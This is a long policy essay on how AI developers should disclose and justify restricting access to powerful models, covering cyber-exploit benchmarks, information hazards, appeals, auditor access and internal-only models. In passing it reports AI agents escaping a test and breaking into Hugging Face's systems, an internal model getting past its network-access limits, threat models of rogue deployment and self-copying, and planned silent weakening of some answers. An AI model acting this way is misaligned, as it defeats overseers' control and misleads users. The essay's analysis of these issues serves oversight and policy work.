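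Fort acknowledged that the models didn't have to search for the right code and that none of them built and ran an attack. A reader suggested showing the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and most still reported a flaw in it. Only one model answered correctly every time for both the flawed and the repaired code.

Later tests don't support some readers' conclusion that any cheap model could do what Mythos did. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester, describes an experiment in which the security firm Semgrep gave several models the right files but not the right lines, and none found either flaw. Fort's instructions for the OpenBSD code had also pointed the models towards the arithmetic that causes the problem.

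But Aisle then did much of the searching with cheap models too. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that sent them through the whole core of both operating systems, where they found real flaws. According to the essay on Mythos, they rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw, though Aisle did not claim that they rediscovered the OpenBSD one. A third firm, Vidoc Security, used Opus 4.6 with an open-source tool and reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in three runs out of three. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that GPT-5.4 missed it every time with the same tool. Opus 4.6 had failed in Semgrep's test, so the software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model.

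None of these firms is neutral. Aisle sells a system for finding flaws, and Anthropic sells models. Schneier, who cited Aisle's work, apparently advises the company. These interests are a good reason to prefer tests that other people can repeat.

### Compared with what?

Aisle found the weak point in Anthropic's case, which is that a model's skill doesn't justify restricting it if attackers can get the same skill elsewhere. If a share *r* of attempts at some harmful task succeed with the restricted model, and a share *q* succeed with the best model attackers can already get, then the restriction prevents at most a share *r* − *q* of attempts from succeeding.

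That difference varies widely between tasks. It was roughly zero for spotting the FreeBSD flaw in the right piece of code, because every cheap model could do it. On CyberGym it was about 16 points if the alternative is Opus 4.6. It was 46 points on ExploitBench, an academic test from May in which models build attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took full control in 21 cases (51%) across several attempts. The only other model on the scoreboard to take full control did so in two cases (5%), using its developer's own software.

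Anthropic's reason therefore withstands Aisle's challenge if it concerns building attacks, but much of it fails if it concerns finding flaws. Anthropic acknowledged this in May, when it wrote that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. It had published strong figures on exploits in April, but the headlines focused on the number of flaws. A one-line reason that named exploit building would have prevented some of the dispute.

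A developer comparing its restricted model with public ones should report results for both the best downloadable model and the best one on sale, because strong safeguards may make the latter useless to an attacker. Both results go out of date. GLM-5.3 caught up at finding known flaws in August, so a reason for restricting access written in April would have needed revising.

Restriction also makes these comparisons harder to check. Ee and Kraprayoon list this as a drawback, since most researchers can run every model except the restricted one. ExploitBench shows a way around this. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview itself, and the academics who had designed the test verified the results and full transcripts it sent them.

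The comparison can also help with doubts about motive. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported in April that Anthropic was holding Mythos Preview back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. Anthropic may have had both this reason and the safety reason. A large *r* − *q* doesn't rule out a chip shortage, but it shows that the safety reason would justify a restriction even without a shortage.

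### The case for saying less

An information hazard is a risk of harm from making true information known. Instructions for an attack are an uncontroversial example. A stronger claim is that knowing an ability exists can help an attacker, even without any details.

Criminals and hostile governments have limited time and money, and most new methods fail. A credible announcement that one method works removes the biggest uncertainty and shows them where to direct their effort. Before August 1945, most governments couldn't be sure that an atomic bomb would work. Hiroshima removed that doubt, so physicists asking for money no longer had to argue that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union already had spies inside the American project, but it still greatly expanded its own programme within weeks of the bombing.

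The argument gets stronger when the developer's evidence is good, because attackers can ignore a boast but not a figure that independent academics have confirmed. The checking that outsiders want therefore adds to the risk. Attackers may also be able to combine details that are harmless separately, such as the field of risk, the type of customer and the date when safeguards will change, to infer what to attack and when. The developer can't take information back after publishing it.

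The Mythos case offers some evidence for this. Carlini and colleagues wrote that nobody had explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. That may have been the most useful sentence in the announcement for a foreign laboratory building its own models. Defenders needed it just as much, because it implied that other companies' next models would probably have the skill too.

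Restricting access to a model because of a particular ability already reveals that the ability exists. When a company opens a programme for vetted security teams, it tells the world that it has a model it considers powerful enough to require vetting. Silence can also reveal an ability. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

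Detailed reasons also help defenders get funding. A hospital's head of security may need months to get a budget approved. The phrase "for safety reasons" won't persuade a finance director, but a figure showing that amateurs can now build attacks might. The news is also less useful to most attackers than news of the bomb was to governments, since a criminal who learns what Model H can do still doesn't have the model.

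In Aisle's experiment, every cheap model found the FreeBSD flaw once Fort had given it the right piece of code and some background. Semgrep's models found neither flaw when given only the right files, and mostly failed even when told which function to read. Knowing where to look and what to look for was a large part of finding the flaws, which suggests that publishing becomes hazardous when it reveals those details. This supports withholding the target and the method, but gives little support for withholding the score.

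These replies are weaker when the danger is not already widely known, as the risk that AI might help people break into computers is. If a model revealed an unexpected way to cause harm, even naming it could draw attention to it. The developer should then name only the field publicly, and could still show auditors the rest.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011 and 2012. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely passed between humans, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier sent his results to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

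In December 2011 the US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. In the table's terms, the papers would have gone no further than describing the ability. The government was to set up a way for scientists and health officials with a legitimate need to see the full versions.

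Sharing the details only with people who qualified turned out to be the hard part. Somebody had to decide who qualified, in which countries, and how to stop the details from spreading further. American laws on exports and public records also got in the way. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together a small group, mostly flu experts, who concluded that no such system could be ready in time and preferred full publication after a delay.

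The board changed its mind at the end of March, after reading revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. Supporters also argued that knowing the mutations would help health workers spot dangerous strains in birds. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence.

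The dispute showed that redaction fails when there is no way to share the missing details with the people who need them, though it didn't settle whether publication was safe. AI developers are better placed to share such details because they already vet customers and work with government testers, who could receive what the public notice leaves out. Vagueness also led many people to believe for months that Fouchier had made a virus that was both airborne and lethal, and a more exact account helped calm the board.

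By then, people around the world knew it could be done. Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta before the board ruled, and the argument over censoring it made it famous.

### What a government secret requires

US officials face a version of this problem whenever they classify a document, because they have to justify the secret without revealing it. Under the rules that Obama set in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a secret has to meet four tests that could apply to an access restriction:

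1. It falls into one of eight listed categories, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of important systems.
2. The official expects its release to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.
3. It has an expiry date or event. If the official can't choose an earlier one, the default is ten years, and the official can extend that to 25. Only a few kinds of secret, such as the identity of a spy, can run longer.
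4. The official is not using secrecy to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, avoid embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that needs no protection.

The ban on restraining competition would be the most useful one for AI. A developer that adopted it could not cite safety if its real aim was to keep a model from rivals. It could still restrict the model to keep it from rivals, but it would have to say so.

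Obama's order also tells officials to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, to put a small amount of secret material in a separate addendum so that everyone can read the rest. Anthropic did something similar in a different part of the Mythos Preview system card. It argued that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but wrote that its most direct evidence was the hardest to substantiate in public, so it gave outside reviewers more detail. State laws that let AI developers redact their reports also raise the question of who sees the missing parts.

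Officials may also classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something that the separate facts don't. Similarly, a developer could read its whole access notice as an attacker would before publishing it. For example, it would be risky to include "one national rail operator" in the list of users and "strong on railway signalling" in the reason for restricting access.

In practice, the classification system produces far too many secrets. Lauren Harper blames the vague phrase "damage to the national security" and the lack of outside control in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute). In 2017, the last year for which the government reported these figures, officials classified 58,501 new secrets and repeated or summarised existing ones 49 million times. The government stopped reporting the figures because the agencies'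 numbers were so poor.

Part of the weakness is in the wording, which requires the official to be *able* to describe the damage but lets the document cite only the category as the reason. On the scale for Model H, the category would be a field of risk, which outsiders can hardly dispute. The government has been even less open about AI. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that the test for which models fall under federal review is classified. An access notice should borrow the classification order's four tests and require the developer to write down the description of damage.

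Another provision worth copying lets people with authorised access to a secret challenge its classification, and requires agencies to protect them from retaliation and offer an impartial review. At an AI company, the people raising challenges would be staff and vetted users, who know the model well enough to notice when a stated reason for restricting access is no longer true.

### A reason field for Model H

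The developer could complete its access notice like this:

> We restrict Model H because it can turn flaws in widely used software into working attacks with almost no human help, an ability we class as severe under our safety framework. In December 2026 we gave it 200 flaws that software makers had fixed after its training ended, with the software's normal defences switched on. It built working attacks for 90. The best downloadable model built 8, and the best model on general sale, with its usual safeguards, built 5. We then gave 20 programmers with no security training a day to build an attack with Model H, and 14 succeeded, compared with 2 of another 20 who used the best downloadable model. Model H is only slightly better than downloadable models at finding flaws, and it failed every attempt to take over a simulated water plant. We have left out the names of the software, the types of flaw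 and the instructions we gave the model, because attackers could use them. Both government testers have these details. We also have too few chips to serve every customer, and if that becomes the main reason for the restriction, we will say so here. The security reason expires on 1 April 2027 unless we repeat the tests against the newest models and publish the results.

The hospital learns from this that Model H would help it little in finding flaws in its own systems, so it can start now with a model it already has. It also learns that attackers will soon need less skill, which its head of security can use to argue for a bigger budget. An attacker learns that AI can build attacks for amateurs, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already made that clear in 2026.

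With 20 people in each group, there is less than one chance in a thousand that luck alone would produce a gap as large as 14 against 2. But a sceptic could object that the developer chose both the volunteers and the 200 flaws, and that programmers may not resemble the criminals it is worried about. An outsider could ask the government testers to choose the next set of flaws.

The expiry date means the developer has to repeat the comparison as well as the test. If a new downloadable model built attacks for 85 of the 200 flaws in March, the reason for restricting Model H would no longer hold, even though Model H would be as dangerous as before.

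## What the public, refused users, regulators and auditors are each told

The published reason for restricting Model H leaves out the names of the software, the types of flaw and the instructions, because the two government testers hold those details instead. Layered disclosure means deliberately giving different readers different accounts of the same decision. The developer writes one full record and gives each group as much of it as they need and can safely hold.

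### Four readers of the same decision

To judge the policy as a whole, the public needs to know which categories of users get access, when release will come, and why access is restricted, but not the details of individual cases. A refused user, such as a hospital, needs to know which requirement it missed, how to meet it, and whom to ask for a review. This information is rarely dangerous to disclose, but nobody else has much use for it.

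Regulators need evidence strong enough to act on, in a form that lets them compare developers. They can order changes but may not have the staff to repeat a developer's tests. Auditors, who can repeat the tests, need raw material such as test transcripts and applicants' files, and the freedom to report what they find. They usually depend on the developer's goodwill for access.

Giving each audience a different version also makes it easier to mislead people, since few readers see more than one. Anthropic's figure of 181 working Firefox exploits sounded different once the system card added that the browser's sandbox was missing. Readers could notice this because both documents were public, but if only a regulator had received the detail, the public would have kept the wrong impression. A shorter version should therefore give an impression that the longer one doesn't contradict, and it should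 disclose that a longer one exists and who holds it.

### What a blocked user learns

Far more people encounter a restriction through a blocked request than through a rejected application. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers if the subject is cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers if it is biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page written for the two previous versions, explains that users see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. The conversation stays with the older model until the user switches back. If users turn the fallback off, a block pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same notice and label for when Opus 5 hands a request to a weaker model.

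Programmers who use Fable through the API have to set up the fallback themselves. If they don't, a blocked request returns a refusal with a code for the classifier that blocked it, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, so they can at least tell a biology block from a cybersecurity one.

Telling a user only the subject that triggered a block may not explain much, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats. A hospital analyst who asks Claude to summarise a folder of documents could be blocked because of one paragraph that somebody else wrote.

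When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it did not plan to show users every intervention. Accounts differ over what it hid. The Stimson Center says the hidden interventions concerned distillation, but Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the system card as referring to "requests targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on building leading language models. Anthropic planned to "limit effectiveness" for those requests without telling the user. This is worse than an unannounced refusal, because a researcher may build on a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic soon switched to a visible fallback for these requests too, and promised to return a reason on the API. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

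Anthropic publishes how much its blocking has fallen. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks after it retrained the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users with Fable 5.1 in September. Help Net Security breaks down the further 55% fall with Fable 5.2 as a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two subjects made up nearly all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. If the biology figures measure the same thing, biology blocks are now at about 9% of their June level.

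These figures are all relative. The only absolute figure is from the June launch, when fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. None of them shows what share of blocked requests were harmless, the figure a blocked biologist would most want.

Anthropic has openly acknowledged that some of the requests it blocks are harmless. It wrote in August that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Even after the update, it kept a safety margin, a band of requests that it blocks despite considering them very likely harmless. To show how hard it is to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones, it cited captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Blocked users can learn from this that a block does not mean they are accused of wrongdoing.

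Anthropic charges users for some requests that it blocks before any answer begins, including those in biology, to make probing its safeguards more expensive. It says it chose these subjects because they had the fewest false alarms, but it doesn't give the false-alarm rates.

When OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber in February, it warned only that its monitors might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted the monitors, but the documentation for Codex, its coding agent, explained that OpenAI might reroute suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2. Initially, only a test version of one Codex tool showed users a message when this happened, though OpenAI promised to add the message to the others within days. Affected users could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity.

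### Reasons and appeals

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to send a "statement of reasons" when they remove someone's content or close their account. Fable's notices contain some of the same information.

| What Article 17 requires | What a blocked Fable user gets |
|---|---|
| The type of restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts | A notice of the switch and the name of the model that answered |
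| The facts behind the decision | On the API, the subject of the classifier. Anthropic doesn't promise to identify the words or file that set it off |
| Whether the provider used automated means | A general explanation that classifiers check every request |
| The rule, and why the content breaks it | A public list of blocked subjects |
| How to seek redress, including through a complaint or a court | A feedback button and, for security work, the chance to apply for verification |

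Article 17 of the EU Digital Services Act probably doesn't cover a blocked request, because refusing to write something doesn't remove anything the user posted. Lawyers can also argue over whether a chatbot is a hosting service at all. Closing an account is more likely to be covered. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the action the company takes against accounts on its services covered by the act.

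The article would also be hard to apply in full because a detailed reason helps attackers. If Fable highlighted the phrase that triggered a block, an attacker could keep rewording it until the request got through. Naming one of four or five subjects reveals much less. Anthropic could safely add whether the trigger was in the user's own message or in something the model read, so the hospital analyst would know to look in the folder.

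Appeals mostly cover actions taken against accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that banned users can fill in a form, and that users who dispute a warning can write to the company. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* describes a similar form. For a blocked request, Anthropic offers a feedback button, which may improve the classifier for everyone but doesn't get the user an answer. Not replying is reasonable for a single block, since people could hardly review them all, but less reasonable for a toxicologist who gets blocked every day.

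Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700, or about 3%. The low rate could mean that the company rarely bans people by mistake or that its reviewers don't check appeals carefully, and the totals aren't enough to tell which. An auditor could find out by rechecking a random sample of rejected appeals. If a sample of 300 contained no mistakes, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the rejections were wrong.

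*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) compared six developers and found that few had sufficient appeals processes, although developers were suspending researchers for testing their models. It recommended a fast track for researchers' appeals. A toxicologist or a hospital security team would also benefit from a fast track.

Failed applicants to a trusted access programme are easier to help, because there are fewer of them and a person often reviews the file. For a time in October, Anthropic published a list of factors that *might* explain why an organisation lacked access. American lending law offers a better model. A bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or say that they can ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards, but it doesn't have to reveal its scoring formula.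 A developer could likewise tell an applicant "we could not confirm your testing accreditation" without explaining how it spots forged certificates.

If a provider suspects fraud, it would be enough to tell the applicant, "We could not verify your organisation." Because the applicant might be honest, a reviewer who had not made the original decision could look at the whole file.

### What partners may repeat

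People with access to a restricted model know things about it that others don't, so the terms they sign affect what everyone else can learn. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the terms for Project Glasswing. Partners were initially under confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic says they had requested. In the programme's first months, Anthropic loosened the agreements so that partners could share findings and good practice with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public.

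Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. For example, a bank that found a flaw in software used by many banks would want to warn them, but a strict confidentiality agreement could stop it. Some secrecy is still necessary, because a warning with too much detail can reach attackers before the flaw is fixed. The usual practice of giving the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before the details are published addresses this without banning all warnings.

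The looser terms let partners contradict the developer. If Mythos had turned out to be mediocre, 50 companies free to talk about their results would probably have revealed it. But partners also have reasons to keep quiet, including wanting to stay in the programme, so their silence is weak evidence that all is well. They also see only their own results, and can't tell whether Anthropic treated other applicants fairly.

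Companies can tell regulators more than they tell partners, because the law binds regulators to secrecy. US federal officials who reveal a company's trade secrets can lose their jobs and go to prison. After a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards came to light in June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* told the public that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Outsiders couldn't check this figure without knowing the technique. CAISI, whose researchers were involved in the testing, was much better placed to check it.

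A regulator that holds secret evidence can still publish its conclusion and say whether it disagrees with the developer. This helps only people who trust the regulator. Officials have reasons to stay on good terms with the developer if they depend on it for access to its next model or want that model for their own agencies.

### What outside testers may publish

Independent testers can be more outspoken if their contracts allow it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that testers should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that as recently as 5 October both companies had been seeking strict control over what testers could publish.

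The companies were mostly concerned that embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer's offices, might carry trade secrets to a rival. The parties discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. But a trade secret can also be the fact that shows how risky a model is, and then somebody has to decide whether to redact it.

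Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said that evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't ask to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw let a developer block the publication of confidential information.

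Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is understandable, since a new firm might not know what is sensitive. But a new firm also has the least standing to object. An evaluator that wants a second contract has good reason to avoid objecting during the first, and someone who reads only the finished report can't tell whether that affected it.

A recent inquiry at OpenAI shows how much the terms of auditors' access matter. METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.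 The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been cut. They also admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident had influenced what they wrote and redacted. This suggests that such pressure can affect what auditors disclose even without a hostile contract.

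The other inquiry, from 21 July to 11 August, examined how OpenAI monitors its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had done so. The evaluators found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

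A developer's summary of outsiders' findings can show that they found real problems, since the developer is unlikely to have invented them, but readers can't be sure that it includes the worst ones. Marking the redactions would help a great deal and take almost no effort. Readers who know, for example, that the developer removed four passages from the section on safeguards can at least ask a regulator to look at them.

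### How much an auditor has to see

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, training a small neural network as the auditor in each. They varied the auditor's size, the number of questions it could ask, and how much it could see, from only the model's answers to every layer of the model's internal calculations.

Extra questions and a larger auditor mattered more than access to a model's internals for estimating whether the model treated two groups of people differently. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer that had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different question. For detecting lies by four large language models, initial access to the internals helped a lot, but further access didn't always help the auditor catch kinds of lie it had not seen before.

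The audited systems in the first two simulations were tiny, so the result may not carry over to a model like Mythos. But it bears on the ExploitBench results, which academics verified from transcripts that Anthropic sent them. Checking the transcripts shows that the attacks in them work. It is much weaker evidence that the transcripts came from the model in question, or that Anthropic sent all of them.

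Giving evaluators deeper access also creates security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* and mapped six types of evaluator access against seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen logins, and access that outlasts the evaluation. They favour giving evaluators the least access the job requires, for a limited time. For Model H, an auditor who wants to recheck the 90 working attacks out of 200 needs the model with its safeguards off and a way to confirm which model is answering, but not a copy of the weights.

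Even a perfect audit covers only what the auditor tried. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. An audit can prove that Model H is able to build an attack by getting it to build one, but it can't prove that the public version's safeguards will hold, because a failed attempt to get past them shows only that those testers didn't manage it in the time they had.

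### Sealed documents

Besides the hash of its release test described earlier, the developer could publish a hash of the whole record of its decision. Scientists once used anagrams for a similar purpose. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he revealed that it stood for *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). This let him prove that he had found the law first without telling his rivals what it was. A modern hash is stronger evidence, because someone could rearrange an anagram's letters into a different sentence, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches the hash.

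The developer can divide its record into parts, such as the member list, the dates for changing safeguards, and the test details. For each part *m*, it picks a long random string *r* and publishes the fingerprint *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is the hash function. It then gives each reader the parts meant for them and the matching strings.

Unlike a single hash, this lets the developer open one part later while the others stay sealed, and lets the regulator and the auditor each check their copy against the public fingerprint. The developer therefore can't quietly give them different versions.

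A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the text, but not that the text is true. A developer could seal an invented test result, leave out an embarrassing test, or refuse to open the document on the due date. The auditor should therefore hold a full copy, with permission to publish it if the developer misses that date. Somebody other than the developer should also keep a dated copy of the fingerprints, so that the developer can't replace them.

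### The complete notice for Model H

The developer of Model H can now assemble its notice. The public column contains the entries on users, timing and reasons from the earlier sections, and the other columns add to these. The row on blocked requests applies once the developer releases a public version.

| Entry | The public | Refused users | Regulators | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | 60 organisations, by category and in bands. Up to 25 users each. Evidence required and permitted use for each category | The requirement they did not meet, and what would meet it | All 60 names and the number of active users at each | All 60 names, plus the developer's investors and largest customers, to check for favouritism |
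| Until when | Restricted since 1 January 2027. General release expected July to September 2027, once two outside teams have spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Review every three months | The same, and the earliest date to reapply | Planned date for changing each safeguard | Logs of the 1,000 hours, including partial successes |
| Why | Working attacks on 90 of 200 flaws, against 8 for the best downloadable model. 14 of 20 untrained programmers succeeded, against 2 of 20. A shortage of chips also limits access | The same | Names of the software, types of flaw, and instructions given to the model | The same as regulators, plus all transcripts and the right to repeat the tests with new flaws |
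| Who decides, and price | The company alone. Same price as the public model, free for open-source maintainers | The name of the team that decided | Any request from a government or investor to admit or exclude someone | Internal records of disputed decisions |
| Refused applications | Number of applications, refusals, appeals and reversals every three months | A written reason within ten working days. A different reviewer considers any appeal within another ten | Refusals by country and type of organisation | A random sample of 300 files, including the signs of fraud that reviewers relied on |
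| Blocked requests | Share of sessions with a block, and the estimated share of blocks that hit harmless requests | A notice, the subject, whether the trigger was in their message or in a file, and the model that answered. A person reviews repeated blocks on request | Known ways round the safeguards | A sample of blocked requests, with users' names removed |
| What readers may repeat | Everything in this column | Everything they receive | Their conclusions, and any disagreement with the company | Their findings, without the company's approval. The company may redact only names, attack methods and trade secrets, and the auditor reports where it did |
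| Sealed record | Fingerprints of each part, published on 1 January 2027 | Nothing further | The full record, to check against the fingerprints | The full record, with the right to publish the release test if the company fails to |

The hospital needs only the first two columns. If it suspects favouritism, it has to rely on the auditor to check.

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own auditors, and a developer that disliked one year's report could hire a different auditor for the next. It would be safer for the developer to appoint an auditor for several years and publish its reasons if it ended the contract early. A regulator could also choose the auditor, in countries where one has the authority.

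## Models that are never offered to outsiders

Suppose the developer of Model H, which has 60 outside partners, has since trained a stronger model, Model J, that only its own staff may use. If the law requires an access notice only when a developer releases a model to outsiders, Model J doesn't need one, although it is more restricted. The developer could even escape its duties over Model H by ending the partner programme and keeping the model to itself.

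Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on 14 August that Anthropic's latest risk report described an internal "Model 2", apparently more powerful than Mythos 5. Staff used it heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic's safety framework commits it to covering such models in periodic reports, the first of which was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in February. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 because of that commitment, and a company without one could have kept such a model secret.

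### Why release is a poor trigger

Release is a convenient time to require disclosure because developers already test a model and write its system card then. But they are also in a hurry, and if an unfinished document can delay the launch, the safety staff who should take care over it will probably rush it.

Disclosure at release also comes late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. Defenders lost those weeks of the adaptation buffer.

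A rule that applies only from release can lead a company to set its procedures as if a model were harmless until then. Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* reports that Anthropic did not run all its tests on Model 2 because it did not intend to release it. Meanwhile, staff were using the model in the company's own software work, where a badly behaved model could do a lot of damage.

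Tying paperwork to release also makes releasing a model slightly more trouble than keeping it in-house. The extra work would rarely outweigh the money a company can earn by selling a model, but it encourages secrecy, which a transparency rule is meant to reduce.

Outsiders are unlikely to notice if a developer leaves an internal model out of its disclosures. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal models don't attract the user reports, press coverage and independent research that released models do. A regulator therefore has to know that an internal model exists before asking about it.

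### The case made in 2025, and what has happened since

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys. A powerful AI model can harm other people before it leaves the company. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, and AI agents can pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying themselves to outside computers. METR wanted developers to test models before widespread internal use, and to publish how they decide when to build stronger ones and when to disclose dangerous abilities. It did not want them to publish everything at once, and conceded that keeping a model secret gives some protection.

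In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued that companies might have good commercial reasons to release less. A company whose AI speeds up its own research can pull further ahead of its rivals, and selling that AI would help those rivals catch up. They wanted companies to write a system card before internal use begins and show it to cleared staff and government agencies rather than to the public. They suggested that governments could offer energy supplies and better security in return. They also acknowledged that much of their argument was a forecast, because outsiders knew very little about how companies used their models internally.

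Parts of it have since come true. The main model in the break-in at Hugging Face was one OpenAI had kept for research. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past the limits on its network access. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 November, almost seven weeks after it ended. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of the staff debating whether to keep future models in-house wanted to halt training altogether. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic's spokesperson conceded METR's main point, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

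Outside scrutiny has also improved from a low starting point. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use, some said before and others said after. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

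METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, and it plans to repeat the assessment on a schedule that doesn't depend on model releases. The main weakness was that any company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, so readers of the report would not know if a fifth company had joined and left after seeing its results. California and New York now also require large developers to report on risks from internal use, mostly in confidence.

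### How insiders get ahead of outsiders

The security of internal models and access to them are separate questions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as writing the code that trains the next model, whether or not customers can also use them. An access notice has the narrower purpose of disclosing what insiders can use and outsiders can't. This difference in access can arise in at least five ways.

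| Cause of the gap | What staff have | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | A model that nobody else can use | That the model exists, how far it is ahead of public models at each important ability, why the company is keeping it, and what would change that |
| Deployment lag | The same model, weeks or months earlier | The date staff began using it and the estimated release date |
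| Safeguards | The same model with fewer blocks | Which blocks staff can switch off, and which outsiders can apply for the same |
| Price and usage limits | As much use as the work needs | Roughly what share of its computing capacity the company keeps for itself |
| Further training | Versions tuned for the company's own tasks | Whether such versions exist and what kind of work they do |

Keeping a model internal creates the widest gap between a developer and outsiders, who can't get access by paying, applying or waiting. How wide the gap looks depends on what the developer measures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Anthropic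 may have trained it mainly for internal jobs. A developer that published only the index result would make its lead look trivial.

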